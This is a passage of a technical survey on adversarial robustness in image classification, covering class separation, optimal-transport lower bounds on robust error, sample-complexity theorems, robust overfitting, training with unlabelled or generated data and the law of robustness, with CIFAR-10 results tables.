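$$\mathrm{dist}\big(x',\mathcal{X}^{(y)}\big)<r,\qquad \mathrm{dist}\big(x',\mathcal{X}^{(j)}\big)>2r-r=r$$

The correct class is still the closest, which proves the claim for every budget below r. At exactly r the two distances can tie.

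If the smallest distance between classes, 0.212, held for all possible CIFAR-10 pictures, a cat picture changed by an attacker with a budget of 0.031 would stay within 0.031 of the cat class and at least 0.181 from every other class.

The distances from an input to each class, divided by r, can also serve as the scores of a smooth classifier. Each score changes by at most 1/r per unit that the input moves, which makes it locally Lipschitz with constant 1/r. Moving the input by r therefore changes each score by at most 1. Yang and colleagues proved more generally that a classifier is robust at an image if its scores are this smooth and the correct class leads every other class by at least 2.

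They also checked whether an ordinary network can represent such a classifier by training networks with access to the test pictures. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-40-10 reached 100.00% standard accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack on those pictures. Both measures also exceeded 99.8% on MNIST and SVHN. Because the networks had access to the test pictures during training, these results are evidence of what a network of that size can represent, not what it can learn.

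### Lower bounds from optimal transport

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on a set of pictures from two classes, even when some of the pictures conflict. Two pictures from different classes conflict if they lie within twice the attack budget of each other, so no classifier can get both right under attack.

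Suppose each of two classes has k pictures. If m conflicting pairs share no pictures, the classifier makes at least m errors among the 2k pictures. This bound is exact for the largest possible m. The König–Egerváry theorem on matching guarantees a set of m pictures that includes at least one from every conflicting pair, and a classifier can err on those m pictures and get all the others right.

For example, take three cats and three dogs in which one cat conflicts with all three dogs. There are three conflicts, but only one pair can be formed because they all involve the same cat, so the lowest possible robust error is one in six.

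For whole distributions, the pairs become a transport plan, which matches the probability in one class with the probability in the other. Matching two pictures costs 0 if they conflict and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest possible average cost and the classes are equally common, then

$$\text{lowest robust error}=\tfrac12\,(1-C)$$

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this formula to 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes, cats and horses. Under L-infinity attacks, the lowest possible error was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, found a simpler proof of the formula and applied it to cats and dogs. For that pair, the lowest possible error stayed at zero up to a budget of 40/255.

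*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any number of classes. With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of pictures conflict is not enough to find the lowest possible error. If three equally common pictures from different classes conflict in pairs but the attacker can't move all three to one point, a classifier that answers at random can limit its error to one half. If the attacker can move all three to one point, the lowest error is two thirds. At 8/255 these refinements make no difference on CIFAR-10, because none of the training pictures conflict, so the lowest error is zero for all ten classes. The paper reports that the gap between adversarially trained networks and the best possible classifier is much larger with many classes than with two.

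Class separation is a poor predictor of how hard robust training is. Bhagoji and colleagues found that, in the L2 norm, an attacker needs a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing, so the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. But adversarial training stopped working at a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST.

### Does separation refute the 2018 theorem?

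Yang and colleagues object that the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues is not separated, since every input can occur under either label. The benchmark classes apparently do not overlap in this way. Yang and colleagues also argue that the conflict theorem needs a perturbation budget of at least twice the mean of a weak feature, while the usual budgets are far smaller than the separations they measured.

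The second point mixes up two quantities that Yang and colleagues both call r. In the theorem, r is the mean of a single weak feature, which is 0.03 in the example with 10,000 weak features. In the measurements, r is half the distance between whole images. That distance can be large even when the mean of each weak feature is tiny, so the measurements do not show that the usual budget is too small to reverse weak features.

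The first point depends on whether a finite sample can reveal an overlap. In the same example, a sample of 50,000 inputs would contain about 625 million pairs with opposite labels, and the closest pair would typically be about 4.4 apart. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can bring together only pairs within 0.12 of each other. By the measure Yang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, this sample would look extremely well separated, and its optimal-transport bound would be zero, even though no classifier can have more than 95% robust accuracy on the underlying distribution.

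Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible images while their measurements cover only a sample. They reply that any close pairs are rare enough to be missing from the test set, so high accuracy on it should still be possible. That is true of a classifier chosen after seeing the test set, but the artificial example is a counterexample for a classifier chosen beforehand, because close pairs are missing from its samples even though the classes overlap everywhere.

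Pydi and Jog also warn that the lowest error for the true distributions may not be zero at large budgets. They tried to estimate it by replacing each picture with a Gaussian cloud of noisy copies. For cats and dogs at an L2 budget of 3, the lowest error rose from zero to 25%. But the noise was strong, with a standard deviation of half the mean distance between pictures of the two classes. For two pictures at that distance, even the best classifier would mislabel 16% of the noisy copies without any attack. The 25% is therefore a limit on classifying the noisy copies, and it is weak evidence about photographs.

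Finding benchmark images with different labels that are too close together for any classifier to be both accurate and robust on them would have proved that the trade-off is unavoidable. The separation measurements rule out that proof, but they do not prove that the trade-off can be avoided.

### Smoothness, generalization and dropout

Yang and colleagues then asked why trained networks fall so far short of the perfect classifier. They trained a WideResNet-40-10 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, TRADES and several other methods. Gradient regularization penalises a loss that changes quickly with the input, and local linear regularization penalises a loss that curves near a training picture. A version of robust self-training without extra data adds the loss on attacked pictures to the ordinary loss.

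The smoothness score comes from searching around each test picture for the change that moves the network's outputs most relative to the change's L-infinity size, then averaging these ratios. A lower score means a smoother network. Accuracies in the table are percentages, and the attack is PGD with ten steps. The last column adds the reported generalization gap to the robust accuracy on test pictures.

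| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Smoothness measure | Robust accuracy on training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.7 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.5 | 25.26 |
| Local linear regularization | 91.44 | 22.05 | 94.7 | 26.55 |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 83.87 | 41.75 | 23.8 | 85.29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.2 | 93.45 |
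| TRADES, weight 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.0 | 88.26 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.1 | 91.23 |

The most robust networks are also among the smoothest, as the theorem suggests. But smoothness is not enough, because a network must also score the correct class well above the others. Gradient regularization produced a network about as smooth as TRADES with a weight of 1, but with less than half the robust accuracy. Greater smoothness can also lower standard accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 6 cut the smoothness measure, which is lower for smoother networks, from 2,145 to 201. Standard accuracy fell from 92.27% to 88.92%, while robust accuracy rose from 79.90% to 82.13%.

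The gap between training and test accuracy is much larger than any difference between the robust methods. Adversarially trained networks label 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of the test images. Their standard accuracy also drops by 16 points from training to test, compared with 6 for ordinary training. The networks were large enough and the training strong enough to fit the attacked training images, but much of that accuracy did not carry over to new images.

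To narrow this gap, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely on any one of them. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results without and with dropout, in percent.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.51 → 85.20 | 43.51 → 43.07 | 93.45 → 87.12 |
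| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 83.87 → 85.49 | 41.75 → 40.24 | 85.29 → 73.31 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 85.55 → 86.43 | 46.63 → 49.01 | 94.30 → 84.04 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.46 → 84.69 | 48.58 → 52.32 | 91.23 → 78.81 |

Dropout improved both standard and robust accuracy for TRADES, but for the other two methods it raised standard accuracy and slightly lowered robust accuracy. It also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, mostly by lowering training accuracy. For TRADES with a weight of 6, the gap in robust accuracy shrank by 16.2 points, of which 12.4 came from lower training accuracy and 3.7 from better test accuracy. The highest standard accuracy of any robust network in the table is 7.4 points below that of an ordinary network with dropout.

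The effect was larger on SVHN. Adding dropout to TRADES with a weight of 3 raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout had a standard accuracy of 96.66%. These are single training runs, and a stronger attack lowered most robust accuracies by one to five points. They are still good evidence that part of the accuracy loss in these experiments was avoidable, because dropout, a standard technique, reduced it with the same data.

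### Existence and learnability

The perfect classifier in the theorem measures the distance to every possible picture of each class, which requires information that nobody has when training a classifier. A learner can instead build the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new picture the label of the closest training picture. Yang and colleagues note that the two rules are the same only when the sample is infinite or the full classes are known.

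The nearest-neighbour rule classifies every CIFAR-10 training picture correctly. Each picture is at distance zero from itself and at least 0.212 from every other class, so by the same proof no attack at 8/255 can change its label. A new picture is not in the training set, so its distance to its own class is not zero.

As a control, Yang and colleagues gave all the pictures random labels and measured the distances again. With ten random labels, about nine in ten training pictures count as another class, so the distance to the closest picture of another class is roughly the distance to the closest picture of any kind. For CIFAR-10 test pictures, this distance averaged 0.475 with random labels, compared with 0.479 with the true labels. The closest picture overall is therefore nearer than the closest picture of another class by an average of about one intensity step out of 255.

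The nearest-neighbour rule is guaranteed to resist an attack at 8/255 only if the closest picture of the correct class is more than 0.062, or about 16 steps, nearer than the closest picture of any other class. The average lead on CIFAR-10 is about one step, so few test pictures can meet this condition. On MNIST the average distance is 0.904 to the closest picture of the correct class and 0.990 to the closest of another class, a lead of about 22 steps, so digits of the same class lie near each other in pixel space.

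The random labels also show that classes can be well separated without being learnable. With these labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled CIFAR-10 pictures was 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training pictures, both above 0.062. A perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier therefore exists for the random labels on these pictures, although no method could do better than chance on new ones. Yang and colleagues ran the control to show that the true labels separate the pictures better. They do, but the usual budget is too small for the difference to matter.

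Finding a good classifier can also be computationally hard. Yang and colleagues cite a construction by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn in which a robust classifier exists but takes far more computation to find than an accurate one. Pal and colleagues regard their existence theorem as compatible with such hardness results.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that missing information matters more than network size. Robust self-training gave a WideResNet-40-10 99.99% accuracy under attack when its training included the test pictures and 41.75% when it did not. A nearest-neighbour rule would need far more data. If training pictures of other classes can be as close as 0.220 to a test picture, the rule can guarantee the right answer against perturbations of 8/255 only when a training picture of the correct class lies within 0.158. The closest training picture of any class is typically three times that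 far away. A network can do better if it learns a more useful measure of similarity than pixel distance.

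## How much more data robust learning needs

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks on most of their CIFAR-10 training images but on far fewer new ones. A shortage of data would explain this gap if robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. Several theorems prove that it does on some distributions, sometimes by a very large factor.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

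Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the two sample sizes on a simple distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d Gaussian features:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The learner does not know the vector θ, which contains the mean of each feature for class +1. Its length is √d, so a typical mean is about 1 in size. The noise σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

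Suppose there are 10,000 features, every mean is 1 and σ is 5. A single feature then predicts the label correctly 57.9% of the time. With just one example (x, y), a learner can use yx as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the score for the correct class averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so standard accuracy is above 99.9%. The weights are mostly noise, but this noise is independent of the noise in the new input, so most of it cancels across the 10,000 features.

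An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves each feature by 0.5 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by half the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the noise in the weights no longer cancels. The weights average about 4.07 in absolute value, so the attack lowers a score of 10,000 by about 20,300, and nearly every input is misclassified.

Averaging yx over more examples reduces the noise in the weights. With ten examples, the attack removes only about 7,500, and robust accuracy is about 99.6%. Using the means themselves as weights would give almost perfect robust accuracy, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. This method needs about ten examples to find one.

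Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%, whatever the dimension. For budgets up to one quarter, the averaging rule reaches a robust error of at most 1% once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d. They also proved that no learning method can do much better. If the means are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and

$$n\ \le\ c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

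for a certain constant c, the average robust error of any method is at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is practically a coin toss. The two bounds differ by a factor of about log d, so the number of examples needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

The proof of the lower bound starts from the learner's posterior distribution for θ after n examples, which is a Gaussian centred on an estimate z. To the learner, a new input from class +1 is centred on z, and one from class −1 is centred on −z with the same spread. If no component of z exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract yz from the input, where y is the label. Both classes then have the same distribution, so the perturbed input gives no information about the label.

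The components of z have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when n is far below σ². With a million features, σ = 15.8 and two examples, the typical size is 0.09, and even the largest of the million components is usually below 0.5. With two examples and an attack budget of 0.5, the average robust error of any method is therefore at least 49%. One example is enough for high standard accuracy, but the averaging rule needs about 60 for high robust accuracy. The attacker's shift depends only on the training examples, so the same shift defeats every classifier trained on them.

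In a second distribution, robust learning needs no extra data. Every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example again suffices for ordinary learning, and a linear classifier again needs many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes every L-infinity change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too.

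Handwritten digits are close to this case because most of their pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues built a thresholding layer into their MNIST networks, the networks needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

In "Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" (Schmidt et al., 2018), an adversarially trained network classified every CIFAR-10 training picture correctly under attack, but only 47% of test pictures. When networks were trained on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, robust learning needed more pictures than ordinary learning to reach any given accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, standard accuracy stopped rising long before robust accuracy did.

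The Gaussian theorem does not establish how many photographs robust learning needs. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may have much less noise than their model, and that an algorithm with suitable prior knowledge could succeed on the actual θ while failing on most others. The theorem also covers only robust accuracy, so it may explain the low robust scores on CIFAR-10 but not why standard accuracy falls.

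### The "No Free Robustness" theorem

Prach and Lampert constructed a family of problems in which robust learning needs exponentially many examples. For every training-set size n there is a family of two-class problems with these properties:

1. Each problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
2. A single learning rule finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy on every problem.
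3. Every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%, where the average is over the problems and the training sets.

Each problem in the family has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features. Each of the first d − 1 features is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A labelling rule g assigns a label, +1 or −1, to each of their 2^(d−1) combinations, and the family contains one problem for every possible rule. The last feature is δ times the label, where δ is small, say 0.1.

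For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, log₂ n is about 15.6, so d = 23. The 22 large features have 4,194,304 combinations.

The first property holds because a classifier can round each large feature to +1 or −1 and then apply g. No L2 change smaller than 1 can alter the rounded values. The second holds because the sign of the last feature equals the label in every problem of the family, so the learner can output that rule without looking at the data.

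One attack is enough to show the third property. It sets the last feature to zero, a change of only δ, so the classifier must predict the label from the 22 large features. The learner can have memorized the label of any combination of these features that appeared in training. The training labels give no information about an unseen combination, because the family contains every possible rule, and exactly half of the rules that fit the training data label that combination +1. Any prediction for it is therefore right half the time on average.

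The 50,000 training examples cover at most 50,000 of the 4,194,304 combinations, or 1.19%. Average robust accuracy is therefore at most

$$1.19\%+\tfrac12\times 98.81\%\approx 50.6\%$$

The same argument gives ½ + n/2^d in general. Since 2^d is at least 128n, this is always below 51%, which completes the proof.

A learner that stores the label of every combination it has seen, and guesses on the rest, would need about 16.4 million examples to reach 99% robust accuracy with these 22 features. Each additional feature doubles that number.

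Prach and Lampert also proved an upper limit on the number of training examples needed when the inputs lie in the unit cube and some classifier resists every L-infinity change of size δ. With 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, the nearest-neighbour rule reaches at least 99% robust accuracy against changes of size δ/2, on average over training sets. Their proof divides the cube into boxes of side at most δ and shows that a test point almost always shares its box with a training point. With δ = 0.1 and d = 3,072 values per picture, the formula gives 37 × 10^3072 examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, not an estimate for photographs, whose classes occupy a tiny part of the cube.

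The construction makes ordinary learning unusually easy, because one feature reveals the answer in every problem. It also makes robust learning as hard as possible, because the rule on the large features has no pattern. But in photographs the visible features follow patterns, and a network that has seen many horses can recognise a new one. The theorem proves that robust learning is not guaranteed to be possible, even when ordinary learning is easy and a robust classifier exists. Experiments are needed to tell whether CIFAR-10 resembles the construction.

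### Training-set size and faint directions in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert measured certified robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 36/255. When they shrank the training set, they increased the number of epochs (passes through the data) by the same factor to keep computation constant. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points. More computation on the same images helped much less, and the gains leveled off.

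They suggest an explanation for this steady gain per doubling. If the answer on a test picture depends on a few nearby training pictures, the chance that the nth training picture is one of them is proportional to 1/n. The sum of these chances grows with the logarithm of n, so each doubling of the training set gives roughly the same improvement.

Prach and Lampert then looked for something like the theorem's small feature in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which finds 3,072 directions in pixel space and ranks them by how much the pictures vary along each one. They kept only a chosen group of these directions in the pictures and trained an ordinary and a certified network on the result. The numbers in the table are percentages.

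| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, standard accuracy | Certified robust accuracy, training | Certified robust accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |

The last 2,560 directions contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone labels 85% of test images correctly. The certified network does no better than chance on these directions, even on its training images, because the signal is smaller than the changes the attacker is allowed to make. A robust network can fit the training set using the first 16 directions, but it generalises poorly.

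The last row is closest to the theorem's construction because it combines strong features that generalise poorly with faint ones that generalise well. Ordinary learning still succeeds there, but robust learning mostly fails. The complete pictures are less extreme because their middle directions generalise and are also strong enough to resist the attacker. Without the faint directions, the ordinary network loses three points and the certified network loses only one.

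Prach and Lampert also found a trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy within a single architecture. One setting of the loss function gave 93.2% standard accuracy and no certified robustness, while another gave 76.8% standard accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. The faint directions seem to account for a small part of the 16.4-point loss in standard accuracy, although linear directions are only one form that non-robust features can take.

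### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images even after they have fitted their training images perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that with adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images instead peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls while the loss on attacked training images keeps shrinking. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives robust test accuracy at the peak and at the end of training, in percent.

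| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Peak | End | L2 budget | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 76/255 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

The CIFAR-10 peak of 56.8% matches the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES under a similar attack. Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES and found that it also depends on early stopping, since its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best point to 49.4% at the end of training. Much of the improvement credited to TRADES and other new losses therefore came from early stopping. The peaks in the table are slightly inflated because Rice and colleagues selected them using the test images. A fair procedure would use separate validation images.

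The usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights, masking out parts of pictures and blending pairs of pictures, did no better than stopping training early. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and reached lower peak robustness, and changing the size of the network didn't remove the problem. Only training on additional unlabelled pictures did better. With them, robustness varied widely from epoch to epoch, but at some points it was higher than early stopping alone could achieve.

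This pattern would be expected if 50,000 pictures contain too little information for robust learning, but it could also come from a training procedure that uses the information badly. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, provided that the classes are well separated and the data and the perturbation level meet certain conditions. The proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that gradient descent would find them. They also conclude that some gap between robust accuracy on training and test data is inevitable.

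### When more data widens the gap

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy on small training sets and lowered it on large ones. This contradicts the idea that a shortage of data fully explains the loss of accuracy, since the loss should then shrink steadily as the training set grows. They see adversarial training as a form of data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images. When there are few examples, it gives the network useful information by showing that small changes don't affect the label. That information becomes unnecessary with many examples, but the robust network still has to give up its non-robust features.

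On the full MNIST training set, adversarial training still improved standard accuracy slightly at small budgets. A network trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 had 99.36% standard accuracy, against 99.31% for the ordinary network, but accuracy fell to 97.37% at a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, even an L2 budget of 20/255 reduced standard accuracy from 92.20% to 91.77%.

In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that the gap between a robust classifier and an ordinary one can grow with the amount of training data. The gap is the robust classifier's loss on unaltered inputs minus the ordinary classifier's, where the loss is the negative of the score for the correct class. They studied Gaussian classes and a linear classifier whose weights may not exceed W in absolute value.

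One feature is enough to explain the result. Suppose it has mean y and standard deviation 2, and W = 1. Ordinary training gives it a weight of +1 if the training average of yx is positive and −1 otherwise. Robust training does the same when the average exceeds ε in size, and otherwise sets the weight to zero because the attacker would gain more from the feature than the classifier would. With ε = 0.5, the average gap between the two weights is 0.01 for one example, 0.11 for 16 and 0.006 for 100. With one example, both learners choose mostly at random. With 16, the ordinary learner almost always has the right sign, but the average falls below the robust learner's threshold about one time in six. With enough data, both give the feature its full weight.

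With ε = 1.5, larger than the feature's mean, the gap is 0.09, 0.80 and 0.99 for the same sample sizes. More data makes the robust learner surer that the feature is too weak to use, so the gap grows towards 1 and never closes. (Chen and colleagues give a limit of 2Wμ for a feature with mean μ, which would require a weight of −W. By their own definition of robust training, a weight of zero is better, and the limit should be Wμ. The gap grows with the data either way.)

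The ratio of the attacker's budget to a feature's mean therefore determines whether more data helps. In the distribution Tsipras and colleagues study, the budget is at least twice the mean of every weak Gaussian feature, and no amount of data removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness. In the Gaussian model Schmidt and colleagues study, the budget is below the typical mean, and enough data produces a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Photographs probably contain both kinds of feature, in proportions that nobody has measured.

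Chen and colleagues measured loss rather than accuracy, and in their classification models the gap is never negative, so those models cannot reproduce the early stage in which adversarial training helped Tsipras and colleagues' networks. Chen and colleagues' one-dimensional regression example does reproduce it, because with a single Gaussian training point the ordinary estimate has infinite expected error while the robust estimate's error is finite. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied the robust model on its own in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. According to Prach and Lampert, they showed that a robust linear classifier's test loss on Gaussian data can rise as training data are added, or can fall, rise and fall again.

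### A cost without a conflict

By contrast, Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the standard accuracy lost to robust training shrinks as labelled data are added. They also proved that robust training can lower standard accuracy even when the best possible predictor makes no errors, with or without an attack, and every altered training example has the correct label.

Their setting is linear regression, where the learner predicts a number. The true rule is a sum of three inputs, each multiplied by an unknown weight (θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃). When several rules fit the training data, the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, a simple stand-in for the tendency of large networks to settle on some rules over others.

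Suppose the true weights are θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). This input determines θ₃ but not the other two weights, so the learner sets both to zero. The first coordinate of the input has variance 1 and the second has variance 10. The average squared error is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, each multiplied by the variance of its coordinate, which gives 2² × 1 = 4.

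Next, we add an altered copy of the training input, (1, 1, 1), with its correct answer. The weights must now satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, and the smallest that do are 1 and 1. Both are off by 1, so the average squared error is 1 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 11. Adding this correct example nearly triples the error because the learner splits the total evenly between the two weights, which introduces an error in the weight on the input that varies most.

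Raghunathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in error. Write v for the part of the true weights that the altered examples reveal, here (1, 1), and w for the part that is still unknown, here (1, −1). With Σ as the covariance matrix of the inputs, the error falls by

$$v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

The first term is the benefit, 11 in the example. The second is −18, so the error rises by 7. The second term is zero when the training data determine all the weights, so in this model a large enough training set removes the harm. It is also zero when all inputs vary equally and independently, since the learner's preference for small weights then matches how the error counts them.

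Robust self-training can reduce the added error before then. The learner first fits an ordinary model to the labelled data. It then trains a robust model that must fit the original and altered examples while staying as close as possible to the ordinary model's predictions on many unlabelled inputs. In the example, the second input varies ten times as much as the first across the unlabelled data, so changing θ₂ would alter the predictions more than changing θ₁. The learner therefore sets the weights to about 1.82 and 0.18, and the error drops to 0.36, compared with 4 for the ordinary model.

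Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than ordinary training and reaches the best possible robust error. They also tested it on CIFAR-10, using unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images, a large collection of small web photographs. It had lower standard and robust error than adversarial training at every size of the labelled training set, with the largest gains on small sets. The same held when the attacker rotated and shifted the pictures. Because the comparison is with adversarial training, these results show that extra pictures reduce the loss of accuracy but don't show that they remove it.

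### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Robust self-training can use unlabelled images because part of robust learning needs no labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does, and only the accuracy part depends on labels. They proved that, given enough unlabelled examples, robust learning on the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues needs hardly more labelled data than ordinary learning. Their training method also raised robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the same year, Carmon and colleagues introduced one of the first versions of robust self-training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, with the Tiny Images pictures that Raghunathan and colleagues later reused.

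The two WideResNet-70-16 networks from 2020 on the RobustBench leaderboard roughly show how much extra training images help. The one trained with extra images is 5.8 points higher in standard accuracy and 8.7 points higher in robust accuracy than the one trained only on CIFAR-10, though other training settings may also differ. An ordinary network would also gain standard accuracy from the extra images, so the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and robust networks shrank by less than 5.8 points.

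More recently, researchers have used images made by generative models, as Gowal and colleagues did in *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data* (2021). Wang, Pang and colleagues used better generators in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). These were diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images that resemble their training set.

Prach and Lampert trained on random subsets drawn from one million of the 2023 pictures, which varied the amount of data while keeping its source the same. Certified robust accuracy kept rising beyond 50,000 pictures, but for networks of a fixed size the gains eventually diminished. This may be because larger training sets need larger networks, or because generated pictures are of lower quality than real ones. Unlike their earlier experiment, this one used more computation for larger sets.

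Hu, Leino and Fredrikson reached 78.1% certified robust accuracy with a million generated images, compared with 62% at the same L2 budget for Prach and Lampert's network, which was trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Hu, Leino and Fredrikson selected their images with a model that had learned from 940 million others, and they used a different training setup, so the 16-point difference reflects the number of images, their quality and the training method.

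Generated pictures complicate the idea of a data shortage. If a generator was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, its output contains no information about horses or trucks beyond what those pictures and the generator's design assumptions supply. If training on that output helps, adversarial training on the originals had left some of their information unused.

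## Whether scale can solve CIFAR-10: the 2024 scaling study and its human test

The CIFAR-10 record holder of 2019 had 36 million parameters (weights), and the record holder of 2024 had 366 million. If a robust network has to be very large, further growth might remove much of the remaining shortfall. Some theory supports this idea, and two groups have measured how much growth helps on CIFAR-10.

### The law of robustness

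Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small network cannot both fit noisy training labels closely and be smooth. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of L2 change in its input. For n training examples with d values each and a network f with p parameters, their bound is roughly

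$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

with constants and logarithms left out. The bound applies when the labels contain some randomness that the inputs don't explain and the network's training error is below the level that this randomness alone would cause, so the network must have memorised some of the noise. The inputs must come from a distribution on which smooth functions stay close to their average almost everywhere, as they do on a high-dimensional sphere, or from a mixture of such distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version without this condition on the inputs.

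The proof works by counting functions. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1. The output of a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly the same for almost all inputs, so it cannot be +1 on a large share of them and −1 on another large share. One of the two values has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²), so the function fits all n random labels with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²). At a useful precision, a network with p parameters can represent only about e^p functions, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits the labels is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

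Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, and fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many. Bubeck and Sellke show that this number is sufficient by describing a function with n(d + 1) parameters that places a smooth bump on each training example, with the example's label as its height. The function fits the training set perfectly but gives nearly every new input a score of zero.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, which lies between the 36 million parameters of a WideResNet-28-10 and the 267 million of a WideResNet-70-16. The bound halves whenever p quadruples, with no threshold at p = nd, so it does not imply that robustness becomes possible at that size.

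The missing constants matter too. According to *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), which restates the theorem, the factor in front of the square root is at most 1/512 for inputs spread out like those on a sphere of radius 1. Any function that equals −1 at one point of that sphere and +1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. For a dataset with the size and input dimension of CIFAR-10, the theorem's bound exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters.

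It is also unclear which d to use. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the theorem holds with this "effective dimension" as d. For MNIST they assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150 and so predict 1 to 10 million parameters. The MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues jumped from about 10% to about 90% robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative.

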